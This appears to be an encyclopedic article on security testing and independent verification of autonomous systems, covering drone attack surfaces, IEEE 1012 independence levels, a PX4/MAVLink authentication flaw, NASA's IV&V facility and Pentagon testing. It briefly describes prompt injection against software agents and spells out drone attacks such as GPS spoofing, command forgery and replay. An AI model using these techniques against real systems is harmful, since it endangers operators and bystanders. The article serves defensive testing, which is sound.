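# Security testing of autonomous systems, and independent verification and validation

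## How weaknesses are looked for, and what makes a tester independent

Security testing is the search for flaws that someone could use to make a system do what its owner does not want. Such a flaw is called a vulnerability, and a working attack that uses one or more vulnerabilities is called an exploit. Independent verification and validation (IV&V) is a check of a product by an organization whose technical judgment, management and funding are separate from the developer's. The two overlap, but much security testing happens inside the company that builds the product, and much IV&V concerns ordinary errors that involve no attacker.

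An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses, decides and acts toward a goal without continuous human control. Examples include spacecraft, drones, self-driving cars, robots and some software. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) write that people tell the system what to achieve, and the system decides how. They say engineers have no agreed definition of autonomy, but they find some consensus that it involves independent decisions, limited human intervention and a complex, unpredictable setting. A welding robot in a factory may run all day without help, but they class it as automated rather than autonomous because its surroundings are so controlled that engineers can predict its every move. An autonomous system does not have to be intelligent, and can be fairly simple.

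### Why autonomy changes the security problem

An office computer takes in keystrokes, files and network traffic. A drone or a car also takes in light, radio waves and echoes from its surroundings, and anyone close enough can alter those without breaking into the system. A software agent, a program that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account, is similarly exposed through the text it reads. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the agent follows them.

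An autonomous system may have no human present to notice an absurd command. A pilot ordered to land on a motorway would query the order, but a flight computer without a check for that case would carry it out. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, the report of a workshop with 30 participants, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) observe that many familiar engineering problems become more pressing when a system decides with little or no human oversight, and they regard the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved. Monitoring software can do only part of the missing operator's job. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a monitor that detects weakening brakes in a vehicle but cannot determine by itself whether the vehicle should brake earlier, avoid hazardous conditions or stop altogether.

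Many autonomous systems also recognise objects with neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules written by an engineer. A change to an image that a person would hardly notice can make such a network misidentify an object, and no single line of code contains the mistake. Farrell and colleagues describe the choice between rule-based and learned decision-making as a trade-off, because rules are often easier to verify but learned components usually scale better.

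*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a study of how far machines can check other machines' software, notes that systems acting on the physical world often cannot reverse their actions. A company can often restore a wiped database from a backup, but it cannot undo a drone crash in a crowd.

Testers cannot try every situation in advance because there are too many. Leahy and colleagues discuss a requirement of fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. By standard statistics, a fleet would have to drive about three million hours without an accident to support that figure with 95 per cent confidence. At about twelve hours of daylight a day, a hundred cars would take nearly seven years to drive that long, and they would be unverified in the meantime. Even then, the result would cover only accidents that arise by chance, not those caused by an attacker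 who looks for a situation in which the car fails and then brings it about.

### The attack surface of a delivery drone

A hypothetical delivery drone carries small parcels across a town without a pilot and lands on a printed marker in the customer's garden. Its attack surface, meaning all the places where an outsider can feed it input, has five main parts.

The ground station sends commands such as "pause", "land" and "return home" by radio. If the drone does not check who sent a message, anyone within range with a suitable transmitter can send it the same commands. Checking the sender does not help against jamming, in which an attacker drowns out the signal with radio noise. The drone then does whatever its designers chose for a lost connection, so an attacker who knows that behaviour can trigger it at will.

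The drone relies on navigation satellites for its position. Their signals are very faint at ground level, and ordinary civilian GPS signals carry no cryptographic proof of origin. A nearby transmitter can imitate them and cause the drone to compute a false position, which is called spoofing. The drone may then fly to the wrong place even though its flight software is working correctly.

The camera detects the landing marker. An attacker with no knowledge of computers could print a second marker and lay it in the garden next door, or shine a bright lamp into the lens during the last metres of the descent.

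Drones receive new software over the mobile network. A drone that installs any file in the right format will also install an attacker's file, so makers sign their updates with a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Attackers then target the key and the computer that holds it. One forged update could reach the entire fleet rather than diverting a single parcel, as a false marker does.

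Dispatchers plan drone flights through an account on a cloud service. An attacker with a stolen password can enter a new destination from another continent. Even good protection of the radio link doesn't prevent this, because the messages that then reach the drone are genuine.

### The main methods and what each can find

de la Vara and Schlick (2020), in *V&V methods for SCP evaluation of automated systems*, catalogued 53 ways of checking automated systems for safety, cybersecurity and privacy, a list that they and their colleagues compiled for a European research project with 41 partners. Their groups include simulation, testing, formal verification, the monitoring of running systems and the deliberate injection of faults and attacks. Security testers depend on a smaller set of techniques, each of which misses things that another would catch.

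Engineers can do threat modelling before a product is finished. They write down what an attacker knows, can reach and wants, and then go through the design one input at a time. This can expose a missing requirement, such as a check on who sent a command. It cannot reveal coding mistakes, and it leaves out any attack the engineers didn't think of. The threat model also limits what later tests can prove, because a drone that withstands an attacker with a laptop may still be vulnerable to one with a stolen signing key.

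In static code analysis, a tool searches a program's text for known patterns of error without running the program. These errors include copying a message into memory too small to hold it, writing a password into the code, and using a value without checking it. The tool covers even branches of the program that run once a year or never. But it produces false alarms, and it rarely detects that the designers left out a protection, because a missing check may match no known pattern.

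Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of malformed or unusual inputs to provoke failures. A fuzzer might send the drone's radio software a million damaged messages and record every crash or freeze. This works well for finding memory errors and for trying inputs that no person would think of, but it works badly for finding errors of logic. If the drone obeys a valid "return home" command from a stranger, nothing crashes, so an ordinary fuzzer would record no fault.

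Automated searches of this kind have advanced a long way. Ghanem cites the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US military research agency DARPA. Machines had to find and repair flaws in real open-source software without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws. The machines found 54 of them, produced acceptable repairs for 68 per cent of those, and found 18 other flaws that nobody had known about, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Because the organisers knew how many flaws they had planted, they could count the nine that every machine missed. Testers of a commercial product have no such total, so they cannot work out from their findings how many flaws remain.

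A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system within agreed limits. The testers try to combine small weaknesses into a working exploit, which would show that the flaws matter in practice. The results depend on the testers' skill, the number of days in the contract and which parts of the system the owner has put off limits. They also depend heavily on whether the testers have the source code and design documents (white-box testing) or only the product (black-box testing). The verification standard from IEEE (2005), the international engineers' association, lists as merits of black-box testing that the results come from the actual software and that the analysis is independent. However, black-box testing misses errors that leave no trace in the output.

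In red teaming, a group plays the attacker, usually with a goal such as making a drone land in a particular yard. The team may forge radio messages, trick a dispatcher over the telephone or combine the two, and the exercise also tests whether the defenders notice. Red teaming can leave parts of the system untested, because a team that quickly reaches its goal by tricking the dispatcher may never examine the drone's software update channel.

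In adversarial sensor testing, testers use stickers, projected light or false radio signals to change what a system's sensors receive. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. If 30 of 100 trials end in a wrong landing, the rate is 30 per cent, but only for the camera, software version and weather tested. Such trials find failures in learned components that reading the code would not reveal. Running them in simulation costs less, but the results can mislead. Farrell and colleagues describe a project on robotic capture of space debris in which requirements that appeared satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware.

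Formal verification is mathematical proof that a program or design has a stated property under stated assumptions. Within those assumptions it covers every possible input, which no number of trials can. For a complex system, as Leahy and colleagues explain, engineers often have to prove the property of a simplified model, and the proof applies to the real system only if the model keeps the features that matter. A proof that a drone never accepts an unsigned command does not protect it from an attacker who has the signing key. Formal verification and attack testing can therefore complement each other, as with the DARPA helicopter and quadcopter that a red team attacked.

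### Verification, validation and three kinds of independence

Verification checks whether a product meets its specification, and validation checks whether it meets the actual need in the setting where it is used. If the specification says that a drone must land within one metre of a marker, testers verify this by measuring the distance. During validation, they might discover that customers put the marker under a washing line, where even an accurate landing could be unsafe.

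The main standard for verification and validation is IEEE 1012, which dates from 1986. The current edition, approved in 2024 and published in August 2025, defines the two together as determining whether the products of a development activity conform to its requirements, and whether the product satisfies its intended use and its users' needs (IEEE, 2025). The 2004 edition has almost the same sentence, but with "software" instead of "product". The word changed because the standard now covers whole systems and hardware too. The current edition's keywords include independent V&V, security analysis, artificial intelligence and machine learning.

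IEEE explained independence in an annex to the 2004 edition of its standard, and kept an annex on the subject in the next edition (IEEE, 2012). The annex is informative, meaning it offers guidance but sets no requirements. It divides independence into technical, managerial and financial independence. Recent accounts of the standard use the same division, including *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, which draws on the 2016 edition, and *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a paper on checking software written by AI agents.

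Technical independence starts with people who took no part in the development. They form their own understanding of the problem and the proposed solution, because those close to a design overlook subtle errors in it. They also use their own test tools. IEEE allows them to share a compiler or an expensive simulator with the developer, but they must first check the shared tool for errors that would hide errors in the product.

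Managerial independence means that an organisation separate from both the development group and the project's management is responsible for checking. The checkers choose which parts to examine, which techniques to use and what schedule to follow. They send their findings to the developers and the project's management at the same time, without needing the developers' approval first.

Financial independence means that someone other than the developer controls the testers' budget. Without it, a developer who is running late can spend the testing money on finishing the product.

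Few projects have all three in full. IEEE describes five common arrangements and grades them:

| Form | Technical | Managerial | Financial | Who does the checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous | A separate organisation |
| Modified | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous | A separate team that reports to the main contractor, which also builds some or all of the system |
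| Integrated | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous | A separate organisation that works side by side with the developers |
| Internal | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Other staff of the developer's own firm |
| Embedded | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | The developer's staff, who check mainly that colleagues follow procedure |

A drone start-up would probably choose the internal form, which gives it checkers who already know the system. IEEE warns that these checkers may share the assumptions that hid an error from the developers, that colleagues may press them to be lenient, and that the development group controls the budget. According to Ghanem, the 2016 edition defines IV&V as work by an organisation with all three kinds of independence, so a firm that applies the term to its internal team uses it loosely. IEEE leaves the word "independent" out of its name for the embedded form.

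How much independence a project needs depends on what could go wrong. IEEE sorts software into four integrity levels by the severity of an error's consequences and the likelihood of the conditions that contribute to it. Regulations and other standards generally require the classical form of independence at the highest level, where lives or a whole mission may be lost. *Who Verifies the Builder?* cites a comparable rule in aviation, the software standard DO-178C, which scales both the checks and their independence with the software's level. Likelihood is an awkward measure for security, because a combination of conditions that would arise by chance once in ten years can arise at any time if an attacker arranges it. A rating based on chance may therefore put the component a level too low.

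Separate people can also make the same mistakes. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 programs written independently to the same specification. Ghanem recounts that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been unrelated. Some problems are hard for everyone, and people with similar training make similar mistakes.

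Ghanem puts this into a formula. Let *b* be the probability that a developer leaves a flaw in a given situation, and *t* the probability that a tester misses it there. If the two work separately in each situation, the average probability that a flaw arises and escapes is

P(escape) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where E is the average over all situations and Cov, the covariance, measures how far *b* and *t* rise and fall together. Suppose that half of the situations are easy and half are hard. The developer leaves flaws in 2 per cent of the easy ones and 20 per cent of the hard ones, and the tester misses 10 per cent of the flaws in easy situations and 70 per cent in hard ones. The averages are 11 and 40 per cent, so a manager who multiplied them would expect 4.4 per cent of situations to end with an undetected flaw. The true figure is 7.1 per cent, because the tester is weakest where the developer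 is. Ghanem proposes the ratio of the two figures, here about 1.6, as a measure of independence. A ratio of 1 means unrelated failures, and a ratio below 1 means that the tester is strongest where the developer is weak.

This weakens the case for judging independence by organisational separation alone. A second firm that hires from the same universities and works through the same checklist can satisfy all three IEEE criteria and still add little. Fuzzers, static analysers and proofs may add more because they do not depend on a human reviewer's habits, and Ghanem argues that they can restore independence for the classes of fault they cover.

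### Developer testing and independent work compared

In developer testing, the organisation building the system plans, runs and judges the tests. The main purpose is to get the product working and show that it meets the specification. Independent testers have more reason to ask what else the product does. NASA's *SWE-141*, the handbook entry that governs the work of the agency's permanent independent verification body, includes the questions of whether software avoids unintended behaviour and still functions under adverse conditions. Good developers ask these questions too, but usually after meeting the deadline for the main function has taken most of their time.

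Developers test from the first day. IV&V in the IEEE sense also runs alongside development, since a wrong requirement takes far less work to correct before anyone has written code for it. Other outside checks come later. Type approval, a government's certification of a vehicle model before it may be sold, comes near the end of development, and independent security researchers often begin only when they can buy the product. Even a thorough check becomes outdated as the maker releases updates. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a proposal for licensed bodies to assess AI systems, recommends that verification continue after deployment and draw on incidents and real use.

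The developer clearly has better access, with source code, design notes, test equipment and the colleague who wrote the module all available. An independent team has whatever its contract provides. If the contract provides little, the team can reconstruct the program from the shipped product, which IEEE describes as time-consuming, or study the developer's own test records. IEEE does not count a review of those records as a totally independent analysis, because the review can go no further than the original tests.

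Incentives have a less obvious effect. Few developers want to ship a dangerous product, but they do want to ship, and NASA mentions unintentional bias alongside conflicts of interest. An engineer who misunderstood a requirement while writing the code will probably misunderstand it the same way while writing the test, so the test won't catch the error. Expertise isn't enough to prevent this, as NASA found problems well into operations on the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station even though its best engineers were involved.

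Outside testers have interests of their own. The client pays them and decides whom to hire next year, which is the kind of pressure IEEE's financial criterion is meant to prevent. *5.1.1 Independent Testing*, a set of study notes for a software testers' examination, is therefore too hopeful in listing, as a benefit of independence, that testers from another company can report without political pressure from the company that hired them. A security firm can also gain publicity from an alarming result.

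Testing arrangements also differ in who learns of the findings. A developer keeps its own test results and decides what to tell customers. Under IEEE's managerial criterion, the project's management receives the findings at the same time as the developers. This protects the system's buyer but does not guarantee that the public will be told. Researchers without a contract usually practise coordinated disclosure, in which they report a vulnerability privately to the maker and publish after allowing time for a fix.

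Developers do some of this work better than any outsider could. They know which shortcut someone took in the radio module and why. They can run thousands of tests overnight after each change and repair a fault the day they find it, while an outside team may spend its first weeks learning how the system works. The examination notes list isolation from the development team as a drawback of independence. IEEE's integrated form is meant to combine the strengths of both groups. Outside checkers work beside the developers and comment on unfinished work, but lose some of their fresh view.

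The number of findings is a poor guide to how well the developers or the verification team are doing. IEEE suggests dividing the number of errors the verification team found by the number found from all sources. A low ratio may mean that the developers caught nearly everything themselves or that the verification team is weak, and IEEE acknowledges that the ratio alone is not enough to tell which.

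### One command, two tests

The invented drone's specification requires it to end its delivery and fly to its stored home point when it receives "return home" from the ground station. The developer's test engineer launches the drone, sends the command halfway to the customer and watches it turn round, fly back and land. The engineer repeats the trial in wind, with a low battery and with a heavy parcel. The drone passes each time, and the test is sound as verification.

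An independent tester begins with a threat model. In this one, the attacker is within radio range and has an ordinary transmitter and a public description of the message format, but no secret key. The tester sends the same "return home" message from a transmitter that the company has never registered. If the drone turns round, it still meets the written requirement, which doesn't mention other senders, but it fails validation because the company needs a drone that only the company can recall.

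Given that result, the tester can record a genuine command and replay it the next day. The tester can also try changing the stored home point and then sending "return home". If this works, an attacker could use the same method to make the drone fly to them with its parcel.

Real projects have treated the return-home function mainly as a safety matter. Farrell and colleagues describe work on drones that inspect underground mines, where satellite positioning is unavailable and a drone that loses its signal has to retrace its path and land. The engineers analysed the hazards, derived safety requirements and tested in the laboratory and in simulation. The list of main hazards covers collisions, flying too close to surfaces, damage to the drone and, at worst, fire or explosion, but not a hostile sender.

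The drone in that project was built around PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot that has had the weakness from the invented example. PX4 exchanges messages with ground stations through a protocol called MAVLink. NIST's *CVE-2026-1579 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US national vulnerability database, states that MAVLink does not require cryptographic authentication by default. Unless the operator switches on message signing, anyone with access to the link can send any message, including one that opens an interactive command line on the drone. The US government's industrial security team scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or critical. Someone outside the project found it. MITRE's *PX4 Autopilot Missing authentication for critical function* (2026) credits Dolev Aviv of the security company Cyviation, who reported it to the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

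PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments* explains that the developers left messages on this link unauthenticated on purpose, for development and testing, and that anyone who puts a drone into service must secure the connection. An open link is therefore arguably the operator's fault, but a default stays in place until somebody changes it, and this change is easy to get wrong. According to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, the operator must both set a parameter and install a secret key to switch signing on. Without the key, the drone accepts every message, whatever the parameter's value. An engineer who checked only the parameter would miss the open link, which a tester with a second transmitter would find by sending one unsigned message.

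## NASA's permanent independent verification body

NASA keeps a permanent organisation to look for errors in its own spacecraft software before launch. The Katherine Johnson Independent Verification and Validation Facility in Fairmont, West Virginia, dates from 1993 and has more than 275 people, according to NASA's *Katherine Johnson IV&V Facility*. Its staff check the software of the agency's most expensive and dangerous missions, including crewed spacecraft, planetary probes and space telescopes. Most of the work concerns ordinary mistakes, and security is a newer and smaller part.

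### Origins in the Challenger accident

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014), an audit by the agency's inspector general, traces the IV&V programme to the recommendations of the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In 1988 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science and engineering, learned that the company that wrote the shuttle's software had also verified and validated it. The Council recommended giving IV&V to bodies separate from the shuttle programme and from the NASA centres that developed and operated the shuttle. NASA's headquarters safety office then became responsible for the IV&V programme.

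In the 1992 budget, Congress required NASA to provide $10 million to West Virginia University for an IV&V facility. Builders finished the offices in May 1994.

In 1993 a second National Research Council committee reported on the shuttle's flight software. It was chaired by Nancy Leveson, who with John Knight had run the 1986 experiment on independently written programs. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* presents the committee's case for independence, including its view that outsiders' fresh viewpoint is critical. US Air Force representatives told the committee that independent teams had found errors everyone else would have missed. They also believed that just having a capable outside team gave developers a strong incentive to work carefully. The committee reported this as the Air Force's experience and gave no error counts to support it.

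Seven years after the accident, verification of the shuttle's flight software still wasn't fully independent. Two contractors, Intermetrics and Smith Advanced Technology, checked the software, but they reported to NASA at the same level as the companies that wrote it. The committee classed this as modified IV&V, in which checkers and developers get their direction and money from the same organisation. Intermetrics concentrated on the ascent and descent software, and looked at other parts only when the shuttle programme raised a pressing issue. The committee noted that the Air Force and Navy sometimes had checkers report to a group completely outside the programme.

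### Which projects must have it

Under a rule called SWE-141, NASA's programme managers must arrange IV&V for every Category 1 project. That category includes human spaceflight, projects that cost more than $1 billion over their lifetime, and projects with significant radioactive content. The rule also covers Category 2 projects with Class A or Class B payloads, the classes for which NASA tolerates the least risk. Category 2 projects cost between $250 million and $1 billion, or less if NASA gives them high priority, for example because they use unproven technology.

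The head of a mission directorate, the NASA division responsible for a group of missions, can add other projects. An earlier version of the rule gave this choice to the agency's safety chief. The change arguably made the selection less independent, because an official responsible for the missions now decides which of the smaller ones need an outside check.

If the central programme lacks the money to provide IV&V for a project that qualifies, the project must pay for the service itself or obtain a formal waiver. For 2014 NASA identified 17 projects for IV&V and funded 13, and NASA OIG found that it could have funded only nine without an extra $7.8 million from Congress. The four it did not fund were three Earth-observing satellites and a communications satellite.

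The communications satellite TDRS-K had been in the same position in 2009. Its managers arranged additional checks by people who had not developed the software, but these checks were not independent in management or funding. After launch, the flight software let noise from a gyroscope interfere with the satellite's orbit operations, and controllers had to send up a software change. The inspector general acknowledged that the IV&V programme might not have caught the problem. But the programme had listed "achieving orbit" as a high-risk capability and could have examined the software that controlled the gyroscope.

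The auditors also found that the project's risk database contained no record of the problem, so managers of similar satellites could not easily learn from it. NASA agreed to document the risk of going without IV&V whenever it granted a waiver. An earlier audit, NASA OIG's *Independent Verification and Validation of Software* (2003), had found that NASA had not made sure that someone assessed every applicable project to decide how much IV&V it needed.

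### How NASA secures independence

Most of the analysts work for contractors, which supplied 224 of the programme's 273 people in 2014. To protect the analysts' technical independence, NASA does not allow an IV&V contractor to belong to a company associated with the developer.

The programme comes under the headquarters safety office to give it managerial independence, but the separation isn't perfect. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, which builds spacecraft, provides the programme's administrative support. Goddard's director and the mission directorates also have seats on the board that recommends which projects to fund.

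Sometimes NASA lets a developer hire another firm for IV&V. That firm's contract is with the developer, so NASA may appoint a surveillance team to attend meetings, read the firm's reports and make sure its findings reach the right people. NASA's handbook topic on such teams, *8.06*, notes that they do not normally perform technical analysis themselves.

The programme has its own budget to keep it financially independent, but expenses other than verification can still use it up. In 2013 the programme spent $37.5 million, of which $12.3 million went on the facility and general operations. Over 20 years NASA had paid about $82.8 million, including $993,000 for a new roof, to run a building that it did not own and had no legal obligation to maintain. The inspector general argued that NASA could have spent some of this money on checking more software.

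### One project from plan to launch

A hypothetical Mars lander costs $1.5 billion. It chooses its own landing site because radio signals take too long for a controller on Earth to steer it. Its cost puts it in Category 1, so IV&V should begin by Key Decision Point A, when NASA assesses whether the project is feasible enough to keep funding.

The analysts first divide the software by what it does, such as navigating to Mars, landing and taking pictures. They rate each part by the damage a failure could cause and the likelihood of hidden defects. Landing would rank near the top. The developers outnumber the analysts by orders of magnitude, according to NASA, so the analysts cannot examine everything and might never look at the software that compresses the lander's photographs.

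The analysts then negotiate an IV&V Project Execution Plan with the project. The plan records what they will analyse, by which methods and how thoroughly, and what they will leave out. Negotiating it with the people whose work they are examining is in tension with the principle that checkers choose their own targets. As a safeguard, a safety official with technical authority must review and agree to the plan. The analysts revise it as they learn where the risks are.

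One of the lander's requirements is to switch off the engine when sensors in the legs detect the ground. The analysts ask three questions about it:

- **Does the software do what it should?** The engine must stop at touchdown.
- **Does it avoid what it should not do?** The legs may jolt as they unfold high above the surface, and the software must not mistake this for a landing.
- **Does it hold up under adverse conditions?** One sensor may fail, or the lander may come down on a slope with only two feet on the ground.

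The requirement as written covers only the first question, so the analysts would ask the project to amend it before anyone writes the code.

At the design stage, the analysts trace each requirement to the component that will carry it out. Later they trace the requirements to the code and look for functions that no requirement calls for. They also run static analysis tools on the code and check whether software from an earlier mission suits the new one. For the Roman Space Telescope and the Europa Clipper probe, the facility scored the code on about 350 attributes and mapped the areas that needed a closer look, according to NASA's *IV&V Capabilities & Services*.

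The developers run their own tests, and the analysts examine the test plans, simulators and results. A test that only lands the vehicle upright on flat ground would leave the second and third questions unanswered. The facility can also run its own tests in a laboratory called JSTAR, which builds digital twins, software copies of a spacecraft that can run its flight software.

The analysts report each defect to the project's managers, engineers and safety staff, and track it until the project has addressed it. At major reviews they present their results and their conclusions about the software, called assurance statements. They also assess whether the project has met the criteria for moving on, but its managers decide whether it does. The work can continue after launch, since engineers may still be writing the landing software while the spacecraft flies to Mars.

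### Security review and security testing

NASA also requires the analysts to check that the project has documented the known threats from attackers and keeps the list up to date throughout the mission. They check that the software requirements include countermeasures, that the code implements them, and that the project has tested them. They also check that the project has identified all its open-source software and dealt with the risks it brings.

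For the lander, one such threat is a forged command from a transmitter on Earth. The analysts would look for a requirement to reject commands from unauthorised senders, find the code that does so, and read the results of a test in which an engineer sent a forged command.

NASA's *SWE-159* requires the project's own manager to test the software's protections against cyberattack and record the results. NASA's suggestions include feeding the software abnormal values and confirming that it rejects invalid commands. When scans find vulnerabilities, the agency aims to fix those rated high within five working days and those rated moderate within thirty.

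Like threat modelling, this kind of review misses threats that nobody has listed. Secrecy can also make the review harder. A mission's protection plan contains restricted information and may have a classified appendix, so software engineers may receive a security requirement without details of the threat behind it.

Another group at the facility, Mission Protection Services, examines systems more directly. Its assessments can include tests of electronic and physical controls, technical analysis of embedded computers, and simulations that check whether staff and equipment detect and respond to an attack. It also tries to establish what the engineers built, which may differ from the documents. This work is much closer to penetration testing, where a tester tries to get a forged command accepted, than to IV&V, where an analyst reads the record of the forged-command test.

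*NASA Focuses on Cybersecurity of Its Mission-Critical Software* (Lawinski, 2024) reported that the facility had about 12 cybersecurity practitioners, who worked on one or two projects at a time. At that rate, most of NASA's major missions would have to rely mainly on reviews of documents, code and test results.

### Evidence that independence pays

*Evaluating the effectiveness of independent verification and validation* (Arthur, Gröner and colleagues, 1999) describes a controlled experiment that NASA's Langley Research Center funded and that ran in autumn 1995. Two groups received identical requirements, and each designed, coded and tested its own software. One group had an IV&V team, which followed a US Army method that the researchers had modified for the study. The researchers recorded the faults that each group found in each phase and the effort it spent removing them.

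*Verification and Validation Without Independence* (Arthur and Nance, 2000) reports that the group with IV&V found errors a full phase earlier and needed half the effort to remove them. *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998) reports that this group's finished software was also substantially more robust in a test of correct operation.

With only two groups, however, some of the difference could have come from the programmers' skill. Statistical tests on the individual faults cannot rule this out, because all the faults in one program came from the same people. The group with IV&V also had extra people checking its work. To separate the effect of independence from the effect of more checking, the researchers would have needed a third group with the same number of extra reviewers from inside the team.

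Estimates of the financial return vary widely. Arthur and Nance cite an estimate by Robert Lewis, who wrote a book on IV&V, that it adds 10 to 18 per cent to development costs, with the lower figure for larger projects. They also cite a 1981 study by Radatz, which found that savings recovered 20 to 28 per cent of the cost of IV&V if it began with coding, and 92 to 180 per cent if it began with the requirements. On a $100 million project with $10 million of IV&V, starting with coding would recover $2 million to $2.8 million. Starting with the requirements would recover $9.2 million to $18 million, which ranges from a net loss of $0.8 million to a net gain of $8 million.

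These figures call for caution because Arthur and Nance took the Radatz savings from another paper's account of the study, and they wrote as advocates. Their title ends with "a recipe for failure". NASA's own research on the question was not fully independent either. *A Case Study of IV&V Cost Effectiveness* (Neal, McCaugherty and colleagues, 1997) examined the IV&V of software that NASA used on the day of a shuttle launch. NASA funded the work through its joint research laboratory with West Virginia University, and McCaugherty worked for Intermetrics, the company that had been checking the shuttle's software.

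Another NASA study, *A practical experience with independent verification and validation*, found that IV&V neither helped the overall process nor improved the product. The agency's Software Engineering Laboratory used IV&V on two medium-sized flight dynamics projects and compared them with two similar past projects. Four projects are too few to be conclusive, and the earlier pair may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the view that IV&V is most worthwhile on large, critical systems.

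NASA also argues that rigorous IV&V could have caught the unit-conversion error that caused it to lose the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999. This is plausible because IV&V includes checking the interfaces between programs, but nobody can test it. None of these studies gives a separate figure for security flaws, so they offer only indirect support for independent security review.

### Duplication, delay and the power to stop a launch

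Arthur and Nance argue for a second team to verify and validate software, even though developers already have staff who do this, because a company's quality staff and its developers eventually report to the same manager, who also has to meet a budget and a deadline. Staff from four projects at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds many of the agency's planetary probes, saw clear benefits from independent verification beyond those of their own checks. This supports the argument, but it is their opinion rather than a measured gain.

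Distance from the developers can also delay findings. The Air Force told the 1993 committee that the further a team was from daily development, the longer its information took to reach the developers. Easterbrook, who worked at the Fairmont facility, described continuing communication and coordination problems in NASA's IV&V in *The Role of Independent V&V in Upstream Software Development Processes* (1996). NASA responds by having analysts attend the developers' technical meetings and comment on work in progress. As with IEEE's integrated form, this risks costing the analysts their fresh view.

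A more serious objection is that the analysts cannot halt a project. They must follow up defects, but the decision to proceed belongs to managers, who answer for the schedule. NASA's main protection is that developers cannot hold back a finding, but a manager can still accept the risk. The 1993 committee thought the greatest value of verification came from constant exchange between analysts and developers, and that exchange might suffer if the analysts could stop the work. But this is a reason to give the power to halt a project to someone else, such as a senior safety official, rather than leave it entirely with the project.

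### Budget cuts proposed in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration's 2026 budget request would have cut the facility's funding from $43.3 million in 2024 to $13.8 million, according to *NASA IV&V in Fairmont faces drastic funding cut*, a July 2025 report in the local newspaper The Dominion Post. That is little more than the $12.3 million that the facility and general operations alone cost in 2013. NASA presented the cut as part of a plan to consolidate its technical oversight, and said it would allocate $9.9 million for IV&V to support the future Moon to Mars programmes (The Dominion Post, 2025). When the newspaper asked about the consequences, NASA explained the reason for the cut but not how it would affect the facility.

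In January 2026 Congress rejected almost all of the cuts proposed for NASA, according to House Science Committee Democrats (2026), who also accused the agency of doing lasting damage by acting on the budget request before Congress had decided. The administration had requested $2.12 billion for the wider account that covers safety, security and mission services (NASA, *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement*, 2025), and Congress provided $3 billion. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, toured the Fairmont facility that March with Senator Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia, who had raised the proposed cut with the agency.

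The administration's next request, in April 2026, would cut the same account by a third, to just under $2 billion in 2027, according to The Planetary Society's *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*. Spacecraft developers at NASA told Eisner (2026), in *NASA rushed engineers out of their labs*, that they had lost vital equipment and staff because of abrupt relocations. If such losses leave developers less time to test their own software, more errors will reach the analysts in Fairmont.

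## Government testers and the Pentagon's autonomous weapons and vehicles

The US Department of Defense puts a new weapon through three rounds of testing. The company that builds it tests it first, followed by the government office buying it. A separate military organisation then tests it with ordinary troops as operators. For major weapons, a civilian official, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees this last round and reports to the secretary of defense and to Congress.

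Congress created the post in 1983 after two weapons scandals, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The M16 rifle had malfunctioned in Vietnam, and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York had failed its tests. The last round of testing now also includes two tests of resistance to cyberattack.

### Who tests, and what each tester may decide

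Suppose the Army is buying a driverless truck to carry water and ammunition to outposts. The manufacturer first drives prototypes around its own site to show that they meet the contract. The Army's programme manager, who is responsible for the truck's cost and schedule, then oversees developmental testing, in which engineers check technical requirements such as braking distance. In operational testing, soldiers use the truck on a realistic resupply mission, and testers check whether the supplies reach the outposts.

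The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2020) divides the work roughly as follows:

| Round | Who runs it | Main question | What they may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor testing | The manufacturer | Does it meet the contract? | How to fix the faults they find |
| Developmental testing | The programme manager's test team | Does it meet its technical requirements? | What to correct before troops try it |
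| Operational testing | The armed service's own operational test agency | Can troops carry out their mission with it? | Whether it works in realistic use |

For weapons on an official oversight list, the director must approve the operational test plan in writing before testing starts. The director also decides how many trucks the Army must buy for the test, and afterwards judges whether the test was good enough. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office approved 87 test plans that fiscal year. It refused one test plan and one programme's overall test strategy because the programmes lacked the resources to check their simulations.

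After the test, the director can only report, and an acquisition official decides on production. A weapon on the list cannot go beyond low-rate production until the director's report has reached Congress, but the report does not have to be favourable. The Army could therefore buy thousands of trucks that the director had judged ineffective, although Congress would know of that judgment.

The operational testers have IEEE's three kinds of independence to different degrees. They did not design the truck, so their technical independence is good. Their managerial independence is weaker, because the test agency belongs to the same service that wants the truck. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, writes in Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* that the testers "ultimately answer to the service". The director exists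 partly to counter the pressure this puts on them.

Financial independence is even weaker, because the programme manager has to find the money for the testing. For example, DOT&E reported that funding shortfalls repeatedly delayed tests of the Navy's Over-the-Horizon Weapon System, a ship-launched missile, as did the Navy's decision to give some of the test equipment to a Marine Corps project.

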